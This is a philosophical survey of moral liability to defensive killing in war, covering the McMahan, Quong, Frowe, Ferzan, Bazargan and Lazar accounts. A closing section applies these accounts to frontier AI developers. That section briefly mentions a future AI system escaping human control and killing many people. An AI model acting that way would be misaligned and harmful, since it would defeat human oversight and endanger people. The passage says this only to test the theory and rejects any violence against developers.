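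Christie points out that the word "assumption" is misleading, because liability on Quong's account depends on the agent's evidence, not on what he actually assumes. Suppose all the evidence indicates that the visitor is a murderer, but the resident irrationally believes that he is a drugged, innocent man. Quong still counts the resident as liable. If the evidence misleadingly indicated that the visitor was drugged and innocent, the resident would not be liable, because he would not be acting on evidence that the visitor had lost any rights.

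The careful driver does not meet the first condition. Quong argues that the general practice of careful driving is permissible for three reasons:

1. Its risks do not fall disproportionately on some groups.
2. The harms are incidental, which means that they are side effects and not something drivers aim at or use.
3. The risk is acceptable given the benefits that everyone gets from driving. Even people without cars ride in buses and buy goods that arrive by lorry.

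Since the practice of careful driving is permissible, pedestrians have no right that others refrain from it. The driver therefore does not treat the pedestrian as if he lacked a right he has, so she is not liable when her car goes out of control.

Quong treats abnormally risky activities, such as keeping tigers, separately. He thinks they may be permissible only if the resulting costs can be shared fairly. For instance, a tax could fund compensation for people hurt by a tiger whose owner was not negligent. Tort law has a similar category of unusually dangerous activities, and it holds people strictly liable for the harm those activities cause.

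Quong believes that the pedestrian may throw the grenade even though the driver isn't liable. On his view, each of us has an agent-relative prerogative, a permission to give our own life more weight than a stranger's. But the driver has the same prerogative, so she may try to kill the pedestrian first.

### The moral status account in war

In war, this account divides soldiers from civilians in nearly the way McMahan wanted. Given his evidence, a deceived soldier may fire at the enemy only because that evidence indicates that his targets have lost their right to life. If they still have that right, he is liable, however good his excuse. A frightened conscript who knows that his war is unjust is also liable, because shooting the people who resist it would be permissible only if they lacked that right.

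The account also covers some of the frontline soldiers whom Lazar considered harmless. Quong describes a man who maliciously points an unloaded gun at a woman's head and tells her he is going to kill her. The man is liable even though he intends no harm, because people have a right not to be threatened in this way. By the same reasoning, a soldier who aims his rifle at the enemy is liable even if he has secretly resolved never to fire it.

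Most taxpayers are not liable, because paying tax is normally permissible on their evidence whether or not the enemy's soldiers have a right to life, so paying does not treat those soldiers as lacking that right. Quong makes a similar point with two other examples. A voter can foresee a very small chance that her vote will help elect a party that then does serious wrong, and a Red Cross doctor can foresee that a soldier she saves may go on to kill unjustly. He thinks the responsibility account must count both as liable unless it relies on implausible claims about remote causes and degrees of responsibility.

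Quong holds that a person's liability depends on the kind of act they perform, not on how responsible they are for the result. Lazar's argument that many civilians are as responsible as many soldiers therefore does not directly refute Quong's account.

But a similar overlap appears among people who support the fighting. The mechanic who arms a bomber attacks nobody himself. Perhaps his work is permissible only if the people the crew will bomb have lost their rights, which would make him liable. In that case, the factory worker who made the bombs seems liable too, as does someone who voted for a party because it promised to invade. If supporting an attack does not count as treating its victims as lacking rights, the factory worker is not liable, but neither are the mechanic and most of the crew of Lazar's aircraft carrier. Quong's three conditions do not settle which of these views is right.

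McMahan's narrow proportionality gives liable civilians some protection by tying proportionate harm to the attacker's degree of responsibility. Quong criticises this link, which he calls the Responsibility Principle, so a civilian who was liable on Quong's account would lose some of that protection.

### Whether the driver and the resident are really different

Quong's account avoids the dilemma only if he can hold the resident liable but not the driver. He says that we have a right against a harmful act only when we can reasonably demand that others refrain from it, and that we cannot reasonably demand that people give up careful driving. Burri replies that it seems no more reasonable to demand that someone refrain from stopping what all the evidence indicates is a serial killer's attack.

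Michael Otsuka makes the same objection in more detail. Quong distinguishes whether people have a certain right from whether someone has lost it. He thinks reasonable demands determine which rights people have, but only a person's actual behaviour can make him lose one. Otherwise people would have too little control over their rights, and the twin could lose his right to life by looking like his brother.

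Otsuka agrees that the twin has done nothing to lose a right. He asks why, on Quong's view, the twin ever had a right against an attack in these circumstances, when that right would place such an unreasonable burden on the resident. Otsuka is also unpersuaded by the appeal to control, because people ultimately want control over their lives, and they have less of it if they have fewer rights against attack in the first place.

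If Otsuka is right, the consequences for war are serious. The deceived soldier resembles the resident, since all his evidence suggests that he is defending his country against aggressors. If it is unreasonable to demand that either hold back, neither violates a right and neither is liable. Just combatants would then have to spare deceived soldiers, and since they cannot identify which soldiers are deceived, the result would be contingent pacifism. Quong could avoid this by accepting that the driver and the resident are both liable, but he would then give up his main disagreement with McMahan.

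Christie objects that the moral status account also leaves out people who clearly should be liable. In one of his cases, a runaway trolley seems about to kill five people trapped on the track. Albert can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill Betty. He ignores the evidence that the five are in danger and diverts the trolley only because he hates her. The five were never actually at risk. Turning the trolley was permissible on the evidence, as a lesser evil, and a lesser-evil justification does not assume that the victim has lost any rights. So Albert is not liable on Quong's account, although he is trying to murder Betty.

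The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports similar criticisms that David Clark published in 2026. Clark thinks people can become liable by mistakenly believing that they have a lesser-evil justification or that their action endangers nobody. Both mistakes are common in war. For example, a bomber crew may kill villagers as a side effect after wrongly judging that the target was worth the deaths. The crew doesn't treat the villagers as having no rights, so on Quong's account these deaths would not make the crew liable, although attacking the target itself might.

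### Frowe's rule about bearing the costs of risk

Helen Frowe defends a version of the responsibility account and rejects Quong's argument about driving. She points out that he counts the risk of the particular journey, since a driver on an icy road cannot excuse herself by saying that driving is usually safe. But he counts the benefits of the whole practice of driving, so a woman driving to the cinema can appeal to bus services and deliveries that have nothing to do with her trip.

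Frowe thinks the benefits of a practice cannot justify an individual risky act. She imagines a surgeon who must turn on a light to perform a life-saving operation, while power surges create a 0.01 chance that the switch will moderately burn somebody else. Saving a life may justify the surgeon's risk, but that does not allow a man at home to take the same risk to light his hallway, even though both are flipping switches.

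Frowe's main comparison involves three people who each expect a moderately entertaining afternoon. One drives to the cinema, one rides a horse and one hunts legally. Each outing has a one in 100,000 chance of threatening a pedestrian's life. She argues that all three people have exactly the same justification, even though other people drive to deliver parcels and firing guns may do little good overall. Quong's appeal to the benefits of a practice would instead favour the driver.

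It would also leave many ordinary activities without a justification. Playing frisbee in a park is not abnormally risky, but the players get nearly all the benefits while other people share the risk. Frowe suggests the game is permissible because the players will bear the costs if something goes wrong.

She calls this the internalisation model. People may generally impose risks on others for their own benefit only if they are willing to bear at least the foreseeable harm. A pedestrian has no right that the driver stay at home, but he still has a right not to be killed by her. If the driver loses control of the car, she must let him redirect the harm to her, so she may not fight back when he throws the grenade.

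Frowe supports the model with a case about compensation. If Bobby's brakes fail and his car hits Alice's fence, he owes her for the repair even though he is not at fault. Frowe thinks Alice may also damage his car to stop it from reaching the fence, without owing him anything. In Frowe's view, compensation after an accident and defence beforehand are both ways of making the right person bear the cost.

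Quong doubts that defensive force can make risky activities permissible in this way, because many victims have no chance to defend themselves. He compares relying on defensive force to a legal system in which victims obtain compensation in only 40 percent of cases. If an activity were permissible only when the risk-taker bore its costs, we would have to prohibit it in the other cases. Frowe answers that victims who can't stop the car can claim compensation later, so it is enough that most victims can use either defensive force or compensation.

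Comparing the three outings gives a strong argument against justifying an act by the benefits of a practice. It doesn't show that the driver is liable to be killed, since we could instead conclude that the driver, the rider and the hunter all keep their right to life. Frowe relies on the comparison with compensation to show that the driver is liable, but many people who would willingly pay for a fence would deny that they had agreed to die in an accident. She can reply that compensation cannot restore a dead pedestrian's life, which is why victims are usually justified in defending themselves instead of waiting to be compensated.

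Frowe also answers Quong's examples of the voter and the doctor. She says that, on the responsibility account, taking a risk makes people liable only if the risk will otherwise result in unjust harm and proportionate force against them will prevent that harm. Killing one voter after an election would prevent nothing. This is a good reason to deny that typical voters and taxpayers are liable, but killing one of the carrier's many cooks would probably prevent nothing either.

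The internalisation model applies most clearly to people who take risks for their own benefit, and most soldiers do not fight for their own benefit. Frowe suggests that people may not have to bear the resulting harm when others have appointed them to carry out shared moral duties, as with paramedics. Fighting an unjust war fulfils no such duty, so the deceived soldier probably remains liable, as he is on McMahan's account.

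### Culpability accounts

On a culpability account, a person is liable for an unjust threat only if he or she is to blame for it. This was McMahan's own view in 1994, and Kimberly Ferzan is now its best-known defender. On this account, the careful driver, the mistaken resident, the deceived soldiers and an ordinary taxpayer are not liable.

McMahan (2005), in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, discusses Ferzan's version. Ferzan compares two men, each of whom kills a woman who seems about to shoot him. In the first case, the woman has put a single bullet in a revolver, spun the chambers and started to squeeze the trigger, but the chamber turns out to be empty. In the second, she is an actor in a play and her gun is unloaded. Ferzan thinks the first man is justified, while the second is at most excused.

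She separates the condition that triggers a right of self-defence from the restrictions on using it. To trigger the right, the other person must actually be culpable, whatever the defender believes. The restrictions are necessity and proportionality, and whether the defender meets them depends on his own beliefs. Unlike the actor, the roulette player culpably forced the man to decide quickly, so he does her no injustice if he uses more force than he needed.

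McMahan finds Ferzan's account appealing but raises several objections. In one, he adds a villain to the roulette case. The villain has convinced the woman that she is helping with a psychology experiment and that the gun contains a blank. He has convinced the man that she is a psychopath who forces people to play Russian roulette. The gun actually contains a real bullet, but it is in another chamber. Ferzan wants a rule that lets the law permit reasonable self-defence without condemning it afterwards. On her account, however, the man is justified in the original case and unjustified in this one, although the two cases look identical to him.

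A just combatant who cannot tell a willing aggressor from a deceived conscript is in much the same position.

McMahan's second objection is about mistakes by the defender. A woman is about to give a man a sharp pinch in return for an insult. He believes she is trying to kill him, fails to notice that he could walk away, and hits her so hard that she dies. The woman is culpable, so the trigger condition is met, and on Ferzan's account the man's beliefs about necessity and proportionality then justify the killing, even if they are unreasonable. McMahan thinks the killing is clearly unjustified. He adds that the trigger cannot be separated from the restrictions of necessity and proportionality, because how much force is proportionate depends partly on how culpable the attacker is.

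In his most general objection, McMahan asks, "Culpability for what?" The roulette player with an empty chamber poses no actual threat, so Ferzan cannot require culpability for a threat. She seems to think a culpable attempt is enough for liability. McMahan therefore imagines a woman who is trying to shoot a man in an alley, unaware that the man has filled her gun with blanks. A second attacker, unconnected to her, takes aim at him through a small basement window. He can save himself only by shooting the woman so that her body falls in front of the window.

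If a culpable attempt is enough for liability, it seems he may do this, even though he knows she is harmless and has no connection with the other attacker. McMahan then asks why it should matter that her attempt is happening now, rather than yesterday, or a year ago against someone else. At the other extreme, it would be absurd to kill a passing driver because he is lying to his wife on the phone. McMahan admits that he is inclined to permit the killing in the alley and does not know where to draw the line.

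Victor Tadros has a case that makes the line even harder to draw. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, Evelyn and Fred have each hired a hit man to kill Wayne, and the two hit men arrive together. Wayne can survive only by using Fred as a shield against Evelyn's hit man and Evelyn as a shield against Fred's. Many people think he may do this, even though neither Evelyn nor Fred is responsible for the particular threat they would be used to block.

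Ferzan requires some action by the aggressor, but McMahan notes that she sometimes writes as if mere willingness to cause wrongful harm might be enough for liability. This uncertainty matters more in war than in individual self-defense, because millions of civilians may be culpably willing for their army to commit aggression. Unless a culpability account firmly requires that people contribute to the actual threat, it could make civilians liable even when their support has no effect.

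### Defending the culpability account

Critics of culpability accounts rely heavily on the mistaken resident and the deceived soldiers. Christie thinks both examples are unreliable. Someone who has heard that a killer is nearby would normally lock the door. Opening it and lunging at a stranger who shows no weapon seems rash, whatever the author stipulates. Readers may therefore hold the resident liable because they suspect he is to blame. Their judgments about the soldiers may reflect a general belief that it is worse to harm civilians than soldiers, or the special duty of peacekeepers to protect civilians.

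Ferzan also rejects the idea that the resident has gambled and must accept the result. Bazargan quotes her as saying that people in the resident's position also gamble if they do not defend themselves, "and they are gambling with their lives." Bazargan replies that the resident may gamble with his own life, but by attacking he moves the risk to someone who may be innocent. Christie agrees with Ferzan on this point, arguing that a person could avoid such gambles only by becoming a pacifist.

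Quong's other main example is about duress. Terrorists kidnap a man's son and will torture and kill him unless the father kills ten innocent officials. Quong thinks the father is surely liable, even if we can't blame him for obeying. Christie answers that the father may be blameworthy. He is knowingly doing something seriously wrong, even though we may feel unable to condemn him because we might have done the same. Criminal law usually takes a similar view, since duress is not normally a defence to murder.

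Christie's answer would reduce the number of soldiers who escape liability. A conscript who knows that his war is unjust, and fights because he fears execution, would be culpable to some degree. But soldiers who have good reason to believe their government's lies would still escape liability. If there are many of them and combatants on the just side cannot identify them, a culpability account leads to contingent pacifism, as McMahan recognized in 1994.

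Christie suggests that the twin may defend himself even if the resident is not liable, because of the prerogative to favour one's own life. He accepts that this would not explain why anyone else should take the twin's side. Most soldiers kill to protect other people, so the prerogative would justify only a small part of what they do.

A culpability account does not guarantee that civilians are exempt from liability either, since many of them, as Lazar argues, are culpable. If contributing culpably to an invasion is enough for liability, someone who campaigned enthusiastically for it could be liable while a deceived conscript who carries it out is not.

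### Protection and control

Burri's paper criticising McMahan's argument from fairness gives a different reason for taking culpability seriously. A culpable person, by definition, could reasonably have avoided what he did and ought to have done so. He therefore has no reasonable complaint about bearing the harm, whether his society is just or unjust, so culpability accounts avoid her objection about unequal opportunities.

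In her later paper, Burri compares accounts of liability by how they balance two things we want from rights: strong protection when others might endanger us, and control over whether we lose our own rights when we might endanger others. Accounts that provide more protection leave us with less control.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's causal account gives potential victims the most protection. She holds that anyone whose movements are about to kill someone who still has the right to life will violate that right, and is therefore liable, even if they haven't acted. In an example that goes back to Robert Nozick, the wind blows someone down a well, and her fall will crush the man trapped at the bottom. On Thomson's account, he may vaporise her with a ray gun.

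Several critics reply that, by this reasoning, a falling stone would violate rights too. Thomson could answer that only moral agents can violate rights. People who block an escape are a harder case for her. Someone who maliciously blocks the way out of a burning building seems liable. If agency makes no difference, someone who blocks it by accident should also be liable, but Thomson thinks it would be wrong to harm that person.

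Her account makes soldiers' excuses irrelevant, since a deceived soldier who is about to kill a just combatant will still violate that combatant's rights. But it is designed for people who will themselves kill the victim, so it gives little guidance about taxpayers, cooks or mechanics.

Burri thinks Thomson's account gives people too little control over whether they become liable. Losing the right to life is so serious that others should be able to justify it to the person who loses it, and telling her that she was unlucky with the wind is a weak justification. McMahan and Quong require more, but both accounts allow people to become liable by doing something that was permissible, or even required, given their evidence. Culpability accounts avoid this, but Burri thinks they go slightly too far. If a gunman forces someone to kill an innocent person, we would ordinarily say that the killer violates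 the victim's rights, even if the threat fully excuses the killer.

Burri therefore proposes that people are liable when they act impermissibly in light of the available evidence or their own beliefs, and the act then threatens objectively unjustified harm. This resembles Strawser's evidence-relative proposal. On her account, the coerced killer is liable, but the driver and the resident are not. In war, conscripts who fight from fear would be liable if they knew, or had good evidence, that their cause was unjust, while deceived soldiers would not be. Burri acknowledges that her proposal has counterintuitive implications in Quong's case of the village.

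### How the accounts compare

Most of these authors do not discuss taxpayers directly, so several of the verdicts on taxpayers below are inferences from an author's general rule. A "deceived soldier" is a soldier who fires at just combatants because he has good evidence that his own cause is just.

| What grounds liability | Careful driver | Mistaken resident | Deceived soldier | Taxpayer | Result in war |
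|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-responsibility | Liable | Liable | Liable | Disputed | Total war objection |
| Agent-responsibility, with Frowe's rule about costs | Liable | Liable | Probably liable | Not liable unless the contribution is intentional | Accepts that some civilians are liable |
| Treating others as lacking rights they have | Not liable | Liable | Liable | Usually not liable | Civilians who support attacks are liable, or many support troops are not |
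| Culpability | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Usually not liable | Contingent pacifism |
| Acting against one's evidence or beliefs | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Usually not liable | Contingent pacifism, though fewer soldiers escape liability |
| Being about to violate a right, even without acting | Liable | Liable | Liable | Unclear | Total war objection if indirect contributions count; otherwise many support troops are not liable |

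## Justifying killing in war without relying on liability alone

The accounts compared so far all try to justify intentional killing in war by showing that the people killed are liable. Several philosophers concede that this will often fail, because even an army with a just cause will intentionally kill people who have kept their right to life. They look for another way to justify those killings.

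### Bazargan's hybrid justification

One possibility is to combine a small amount of liability with a lesser-evil justification. Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, does this for people like the careful driver and the mistaken resident. On his view, people are liable to a share of the harm they threaten, in proportion to their responsibility for it. If the driver is 5 percent responsible for a threat of death, she is liable only to what a fully responsible person would be liable to for threatening a harm 5 percent as bad. Bazargan suggests a broken wrist as an example. Nobody may kill an attacker just to save a wrist, so the driver's liability alone does not justify killing her.

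The size of the threat matters too. Suppose a careful lorry driver is carrying explosives that are about to kill twenty people. If she is 5 percent responsible, her liability matches that of someone fully responsible for one death, so Bazargan thinks she is liable to be killed.

The driver on her way to the cinema threatens only one person, so killing her does much more harm than she is liable to. Bazargan shows with some invented numbers how hard it is to justify the rest as a lesser evil:

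1. The driver and the pedestrian would each lose 60 years of life.
2. Defenders may do more harm to a culpable attacker than he threatens, say ten times as much. The driver is then liable to ten times 5 percent of 60 years, which is 30 years.
3. Killing her costs her 60 years, so 30 of them exceed her liability.
4. Harming someone beyond her liability normally requires preventing a much greater harm. If the ratio is ten to one, killing her must save 300 years of life, but the pedestrian has only 60 to lose.

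Bazargan proposes discounting the excess harm to the driver. He argues that it is fairer for her to bear it because her choice, unlike the pedestrian's, created a situation in which one of them must die. He does not say how large the discount is, but on these figures it must be at least 80 percent. If it is 90 percent, her 30 excess years count as three, so killing her must save ten times that, or 30 years, and it saves the pedestrian's 60.

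This may seem to count her responsibility twice, first to make her partly liable and then to discount the remaining harm. Bazargan replies by distinguishing two kinds of unfairness. Whichever of them dies suffers more harm than he or she is liable to. But if the pedestrian dies, he is also treated unfairly by comparison, because someone more responsible escapes unharmed.

The discount does not remove the excess harm, so that harm adds up with each additional driver. On the same figures, killing three drivers who each threaten the same pedestrian would be wrong, because it would have to save 90 years to be justified. McMahan reaches the same verdict by adding up the "residual injustice" that each killing leaves, but Bazargan thinks McMahan cannot use this explanation. If each driver is liable to the whole harm, killing her does not wrong her and leaves no injustice to add up. Bazargan's view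 also explains why we would owe compensation to the driver's estate.

Since the driver keeps her right not to be killed, Bazargan thinks she may fight back, provided that people may resist even a justified infringement of their right to life. The driver and the pedestrian may then each try to kill the other, but for different reasons. The pedestrian acts to prevent the greater evil, which is a reason for anyone to help him, while the driver's permission is personal to her. Bazargan calls this a "quasi-symmetry". In war it would restore part of the moral equality of combatants, because a barely responsible soldier on the unjust side could permissibly shoot back.

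The hybrid view answers the dilemma because it doesn't need a single threshold that decides whether a soldier may be killed. But Bazargan notes that the infringements of soldiers' rights add up and make a war harder to justify. On the figures above, an army could kill at most two barely responsible soldiers for each innocent person it saved. The view could still lead to contingent pacifism when the opposing army consists mostly of deceived conscripts.

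Bazargan's account of joint action gives civilians some protection. If twenty people conspire to push a boulder onto someone, each is responsible for what the others do. If people act separately and no single contribution makes a difference, each may be responsible only for their own contribution. The aircraft carrier's cook looks like a member of a joint effort, unlike an ordinary taxpayer. A munitions worker who wants her side to win is harder to classify, so some of the overlap between soldiers and civilians remains.

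### Duties to protect family and comrades

In *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, Lazar accepts a high liability threshold and concludes that any war we are likely to fight will violate rights. To justify killing in such wars, he appeals to associative duties, which we owe to people because of our relationships with them, and argues that these duties can sometimes outweigh the rights violated. He points out that soldiers themselves think this way. In a 1944 survey of 568 American infantrymen, the men said that, apart from wanting to finish the job, they kept fighting mainly because of loyalty to their group and thoughts of home.

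He argues for the priority of these duties with three cases.

1. A meteor is about to kill five people. A woman can divert it with a missile, but it will then kill a bystander. Lazar thinks she should divert it.
2. One meteor is heading for five people and another for the woman's daughter. She has only one missile, and the meteor she diverts will land harmlessly. Lazar thinks she should save her daughter.
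3. A single meteor is heading for the daughter, and diverting it will kill a bystander.

Lazar assigns illustrative weights to the woman's reasons. Her reasons against killing the bystander come to 1,000, of which 100 reflect his interest in living and 900 the wrong of killing him. Her reasons to save the five come to 1,050, or 210 for each person. Her reasons to save her daughter come to 1,100. If her reasons to save her daughter outweigh her reasons to save the five, and those outweigh her reasons against killing the bystander, then she should save her daughter in the third case.

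The argument is weaker if the woman is merely permitted to save her daughter in the second case, because permissions do not always combine in this way. In an example Lazar adapts from Frances Kamm, you may miss an appointment to rescue a drowning child at serious risk to yourself, and you may play golf instead of taking that risk, but you may not miss the appointment to play golf. Lazar answers that the danger, not the golf, makes it permissible to refuse the rescue, whereas the daughter's life is at stake in both of his last two cases. He concedes that readers who think the woman's duty to her daughter plays no part in her permission to save her may remain unconvinced.

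Most soldiers are not directly defending their own families, so Lazar also has to explain how they can act on other people's duties. He imagines villagers who each defend their own families against raiders, and who later appoint the best fighters among them as guards. Whatever justified the villagers in fighting should also justify the guards who fight on their behalf. Similarly, a bailiff may collect a debt for a creditor who has authorised him.

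Lazar admits that the account is incomplete. It does not justify using a person's death as a means, or fighting an aggressor who threatens only a country's territory or political institutions. It can also justify some defensive fighting by soldiers on the unjust side, because they also have families and comrades.

In *Comment on "Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War"*, McMahan objects that diverting a meteor is unlike killing in war. The woman redirects a threat that already exists, while soldiers almost always create new ones. If she could stop the meteor only by setting off a bomb that would kill the bystander, McMahan thinks she would have to let it fall. She also does not intend the bystander's death, whereas soldiers usually intend to kill their enemies. And a soldier hardly ever knows that killing a particular enemy will save his child, since each killing at most slightly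 reduces the danger.

McMahan doubts that a soldier's knowledge that he is saving a comrade helps to justify killing. If the comrade is a just combatant, the enemy attacking him is already liable, so the duty to protect him isn't needed to justify killing that enemy. If the comrade is an unjust combatant, he is liable himself, and the friendship grew out of fighting an unjust war together. Unlike the objections about the meteor, these claims assume a lower liability threshold than Lazar accepts.

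In *A Reply to McMahan*, Lazar concedes that he had not explained clearly how his argument extends to intentional killing. He argues that intention is one of several things that make a killing worse, along with recklessness and the vulnerability of the victim, and denies that it puts intentional killing in a separate moral category. Lazar thinks that killing a soldier who is not liable is among the less serious ways of killing an innocent person, and that some of these killings are no worse than diverting the meteor.

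He does not respond to the point about creating new threats. In his example, the reasons to save the daughter outweigh the reasons not to kill the bystander by only a tenth. The figures are arbitrary, but they show that the argument could fail if creating a threat, or intending a death, makes a killing even slightly worse. Lazar's account addresses the dilemma directly, by accepting a high threshold and denying that pacifism follows, but it justifies only some of the killing in a war.

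McMahan ends his comment by accepting something close to Bazargan's view. He suggests that soldiers who are not liable to be killed are usually liable to some lesser harm, and that the rest of the harm done by killing them could be justified as the lesser evil if the alternative is letting their unjust cause succeed. Lazar welcomes this as a change of position, because McMahan had previously reserved lesser-evil justifications for unusual catastrophes.

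### Killing someone who is probably innocent

If lesser-evil reasons can justify killing soldiers who are not liable, they might justify killing civilians too. Lazar therefore needs to show that killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers, even when neither are liable. In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) argues that killing an innocent (non-liable) person is a graver wrong the more likely it was, from the killer's point of view, that the act would kill someone innocent.

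In Lazar's main example, a demolition worker blows up a building and kills a man trapped inside. In one version, she thought there was a 1 percent chance that anyone was there. In the other, she had heard a voice and thought the chance was 80 percent. Lazar thinks she wrongs the man more in the second version, whereas many philosophers would say that she is more to blame but the wrong is the same. His first reason is that she shows more disrespect by going ahead at 80 percent, because she treats an innocent life as worth at most 1.25 times the profits of the demolition, while at 1 percent she may value it at up to 100 times the profits. His second is that she makes other people less secure. A person who will proceed at 80 percent will proceed in many more situations than one who will proceed only at 1 percent, so others' survival depends more on luck.

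Lazar extends the principle to uncertainty about liability. Suppose the worker kills a man on the roof, thinking he may be a sniper, but he is only holding a camera. She wrongs him more if she thought the chance was 20 percent than if she was 99 percent sure.

Lazar illustrates this with an example in which killing an innocent person is a wrong of 100 if the killer is certain he is innocent and 50 if she is certain he is liable, decreasing evenly in between. One possible victim has a 50 percent chance of being liable, and another has a 10 percent chance. If they are in fact innocent, killing the first is a wrong of 75 and killing the second a wrong of 95. Multiplying by the chance of innocence gives expected wrongs of 37.5 and 85.5. Without Lazar's principle, they would be 50 and 90. A goal worth 40 would justify killing the first person only if the principle is true, and would not justify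 killing the second in either case.

If the first person is a soldier and the second a civilian, this supports the main claim of Lazar (2015), in *Sparing Civilians*, that killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers. *Seth Lazar, Sparing Civilians*, Parry's (2020) review of the book, reports that Lazar gives four other arguments for this claim. Attacks on civilians are more likely to be pointless. They more often use the victims' deaths as a means, instead of removing a threat the victims pose. Civilians are less able to defend themselves. And soldiers weaken their own protection, for instance by choosing to expose themselves to danger. The ranking applies to both sides in a war. This matters because none of an unjust combatant's targets are liable, so liability gives him no reason to attack soldiers instead of civilians.

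Parry tests Lazar's principle about risk with a case involving a rescuer. Two attackers are each about to shoot an innocent person. The first attacker's evidence suggests an 80 percent chance that his victim is liable, while the second's suggests a 20 percent chance. The rescuer knows that both victims are innocent but can save only one. Lazar's principle implies that she has more reason to save the second attacker's victim, but Parry thinks she should give each an equal chance, perhaps by tossing a coin. Lazar could reply that the extra wrong of killing someone who is more likely to be innocent matters only to the killer, but the principle would then give lawmakers and other outsiders less reason to protect civilians.

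McMahan rejects the argument from defencelessness. He says it would imply that shelling combatants on the just side from a safe distance is worse than killing them in close combat.

The argument from risk also requires soldiers to be more likely than civilians to be liable. Lazar wrote in 2010 that frontline soldiers are at least as likely to be morally innocent as the average adult civilian. He can reconcile the two claims because liability depends on how much people contribute as well as whether they are to blame. But his argument then relies on soldiers contributing more than civilians, and he had said that many soldiers don't.

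The ranking answers only half of the dilemma. It explains how a reason could be strong enough to justify killing soldiers but not civilians, but it does not supply that reason. In *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, Lazar says the harder task is to explain why anyone may kill soldiers who are not liable, and that pacifism follows if nobody can.

### Starting from the defender

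Lang (2017), in *What Follows from Defensive Non-Liability?*, thinks philosophers explaining self-defence focus too much on liability, or what the attacker did to lose his rights. Lang considers it more basic that the defender has done nothing to lose hers.

Lang argues for this using the example of a person falling down a well, whom Thomson's critics compare to a stone. McMahan concludes that the person at the bottom may not kill the falling person, who is doing nothing impermissible. Lang replies that a rolling stone does nothing impermissible either, yet anyone in its path may destroy it, so self-defence does not always require the threat to be impermissible. He thinks it is enough that the threat is not permissible and that the defender is not liable to suffer it. The falling person's life matters, while the stone has no value, but the defender's life matters equally.

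The account does not allow the defender to use a bystander as a shield, because a bystander does not threaten her. Lang is willing to call the falling person liable in a broad sense, but only as a consequence of the defender not being liable.

In war, this would let a just combatant shoot a deceived soldier who is about to shoot him, because Lang asks whether the soldier poses a threat, not how responsible he is. This works well for soldiers in a firefight, but it doesn't settle whether cooks, sleeping reservists and munitions workers count as threats. Counting only direct threats would protect most support troops, while counting indirect contributions would leave many civilians unprotected. Lang's view also allows killing someone who bears no responsibility, which McMahan and many others reject.

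### Separating the law of war from its morality

Some defenders of the responsibility account respond that soldiers need not work out who is liable, because they can follow the law. The law lets them kill enemy soldiers and forbids them to attack civilians, regardless of moral liability. This response does not justify killing soldiers who are not liable, and it leaves liable civilians without moral protection. As Lazar points out, a legal permission cannot override a moral prohibition on killing someone who has kept the right to life. McMahan himself says that soldiers should follow morality when it forbids what the law permits.

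McMahan gives two reasons why soldiers should still obey the ban on attacking civilians. The law spares them difficult moral judgments during a war, and one side's violations encourage violations by others. Lazar replies that soldiers cannot avoid those judgments if, as McMahan believes, morality sometimes requires them to break the law. He adds that the second reason does not apply to violations nobody discovers, and that acting on it would require soldiers to give up a chance to save their own lives because of wrongs other people might commit later.

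Henry Shue brings law and morality closer together. He thinks the morality of fighting consists only of the rules that best reduce the suffering in war. Lazar objects that a soldier who realises he is fighting a war of conquest should stop, even if he has obeyed every rule.

David Rodin thinks the law should permit soldiers to kill only people who are liable. He imagines a society that sacrifices one member of an ethnic minority every year. If the authorities prevent the sacrifice, even more members of the minority are murdered that year. Rodin thinks legalising the sacrifice would save lives but still be wrong, and that the same is true of giving unjust combatants a legal right to kill. Lazar replies that soldiers could obey Rodin's law only by refusing to fight, so states would ignore it.

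Separating law from morality is a sensible way to decide what rules states should adopt. But Lazar's dilemma is about whom a soldier may morally kill, and settling the law does not answer that question.

### Accepting pacifism

A contingent pacifist can accept that if the liability threshold is high, and nothing else justifies killing the soldiers who fall below it, then nobody should fight the wars we are likely to face. This answers the dilemma consistently, but it requires giving up the belief that some of those wars are justified.

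Lazar gives the pacifist a further argument, although he does not accept its conclusion. Even if some threshold made every unjust combatant liable and protected every civilian, soldiers and governments would rarely be certain that their side was just. If they were wrong, they would be killing people with a right to life on a massive scale. Defenders of the responsibility account think it is much worse to violate rights than to fail to prevent others from violating them. On this view, even a small chance of being on the wrong side should stop soldiers and governments from fighting.

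Lazar takes this as a reason to give lesser-evil justifications a larger role. He thinks the belief that political communities may defend themselves is as secure as the belief in individual rights. He asks whether it could really be wrong for the Kurdish Peshmerga to protect Yazidis from genocide by the Islamic State just because the Peshmerga would inevitably kill some innocent people.

A pacifist could reply that Lazar criticises Walzer for a similar argument. Walzer argued that we must permit some unintended killing of civilians because wars would otherwise be impossible to justify, and Lazar says this assumes that pacifism is false. Lazar's appeal to the Peshmerga is stronger, because a firm judgment about a particular case is evidence against a theory that contradicts it.

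But genocide is one of the easier cases for a contingent pacifist. Lazar says that nobody can take part in genocide without being culpable, so many of the attackers would be liable even under a high threshold. The pacifist has more trouble explaining what a country should do when deceived conscripts invade it. If killing them would violate their rights and no lesser-evil reason is strong enough to justify it, the country must surrender, and an aggressor could win by lying to its recruits.

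## How the dilemma applies to building frontier AI

McMahan's responsibility account covers any voluntary choice, in war or outside it, that foreseeably contributes to an objectively unjustified threat. Building frontier AI may be such a choice. Many of the people building it think a future system could escape human control and kill many people, perhaps everyone. They continue because they expect enormous benefits and think they can keep the danger small. The case is an unusually hard test of the account because the possible harm is larger than any driver or soldier could cause, and many people contribute to it.

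Applying the dilemma to frontier AI developers serves only to test the theory. None of the accounts of liability discussed so far would permit violence against people who build AI, because they allow killing only where it is necessary to avert a threat, and killing someone who works on AI would not avert one.

No published work appears to apply theories of defensive liability to AI developers. The verdicts below apply published principles, but McMahan, Quong and Frowe have not endorsed these verdicts. In the closest work, *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024), Trusilo and Danks ask what the makers of civilian AI owe to people whom others may harm with it in armed conflict. They argue that developers are morally responsible for any use they could reasonably have foreseen, including uses they never wanted.

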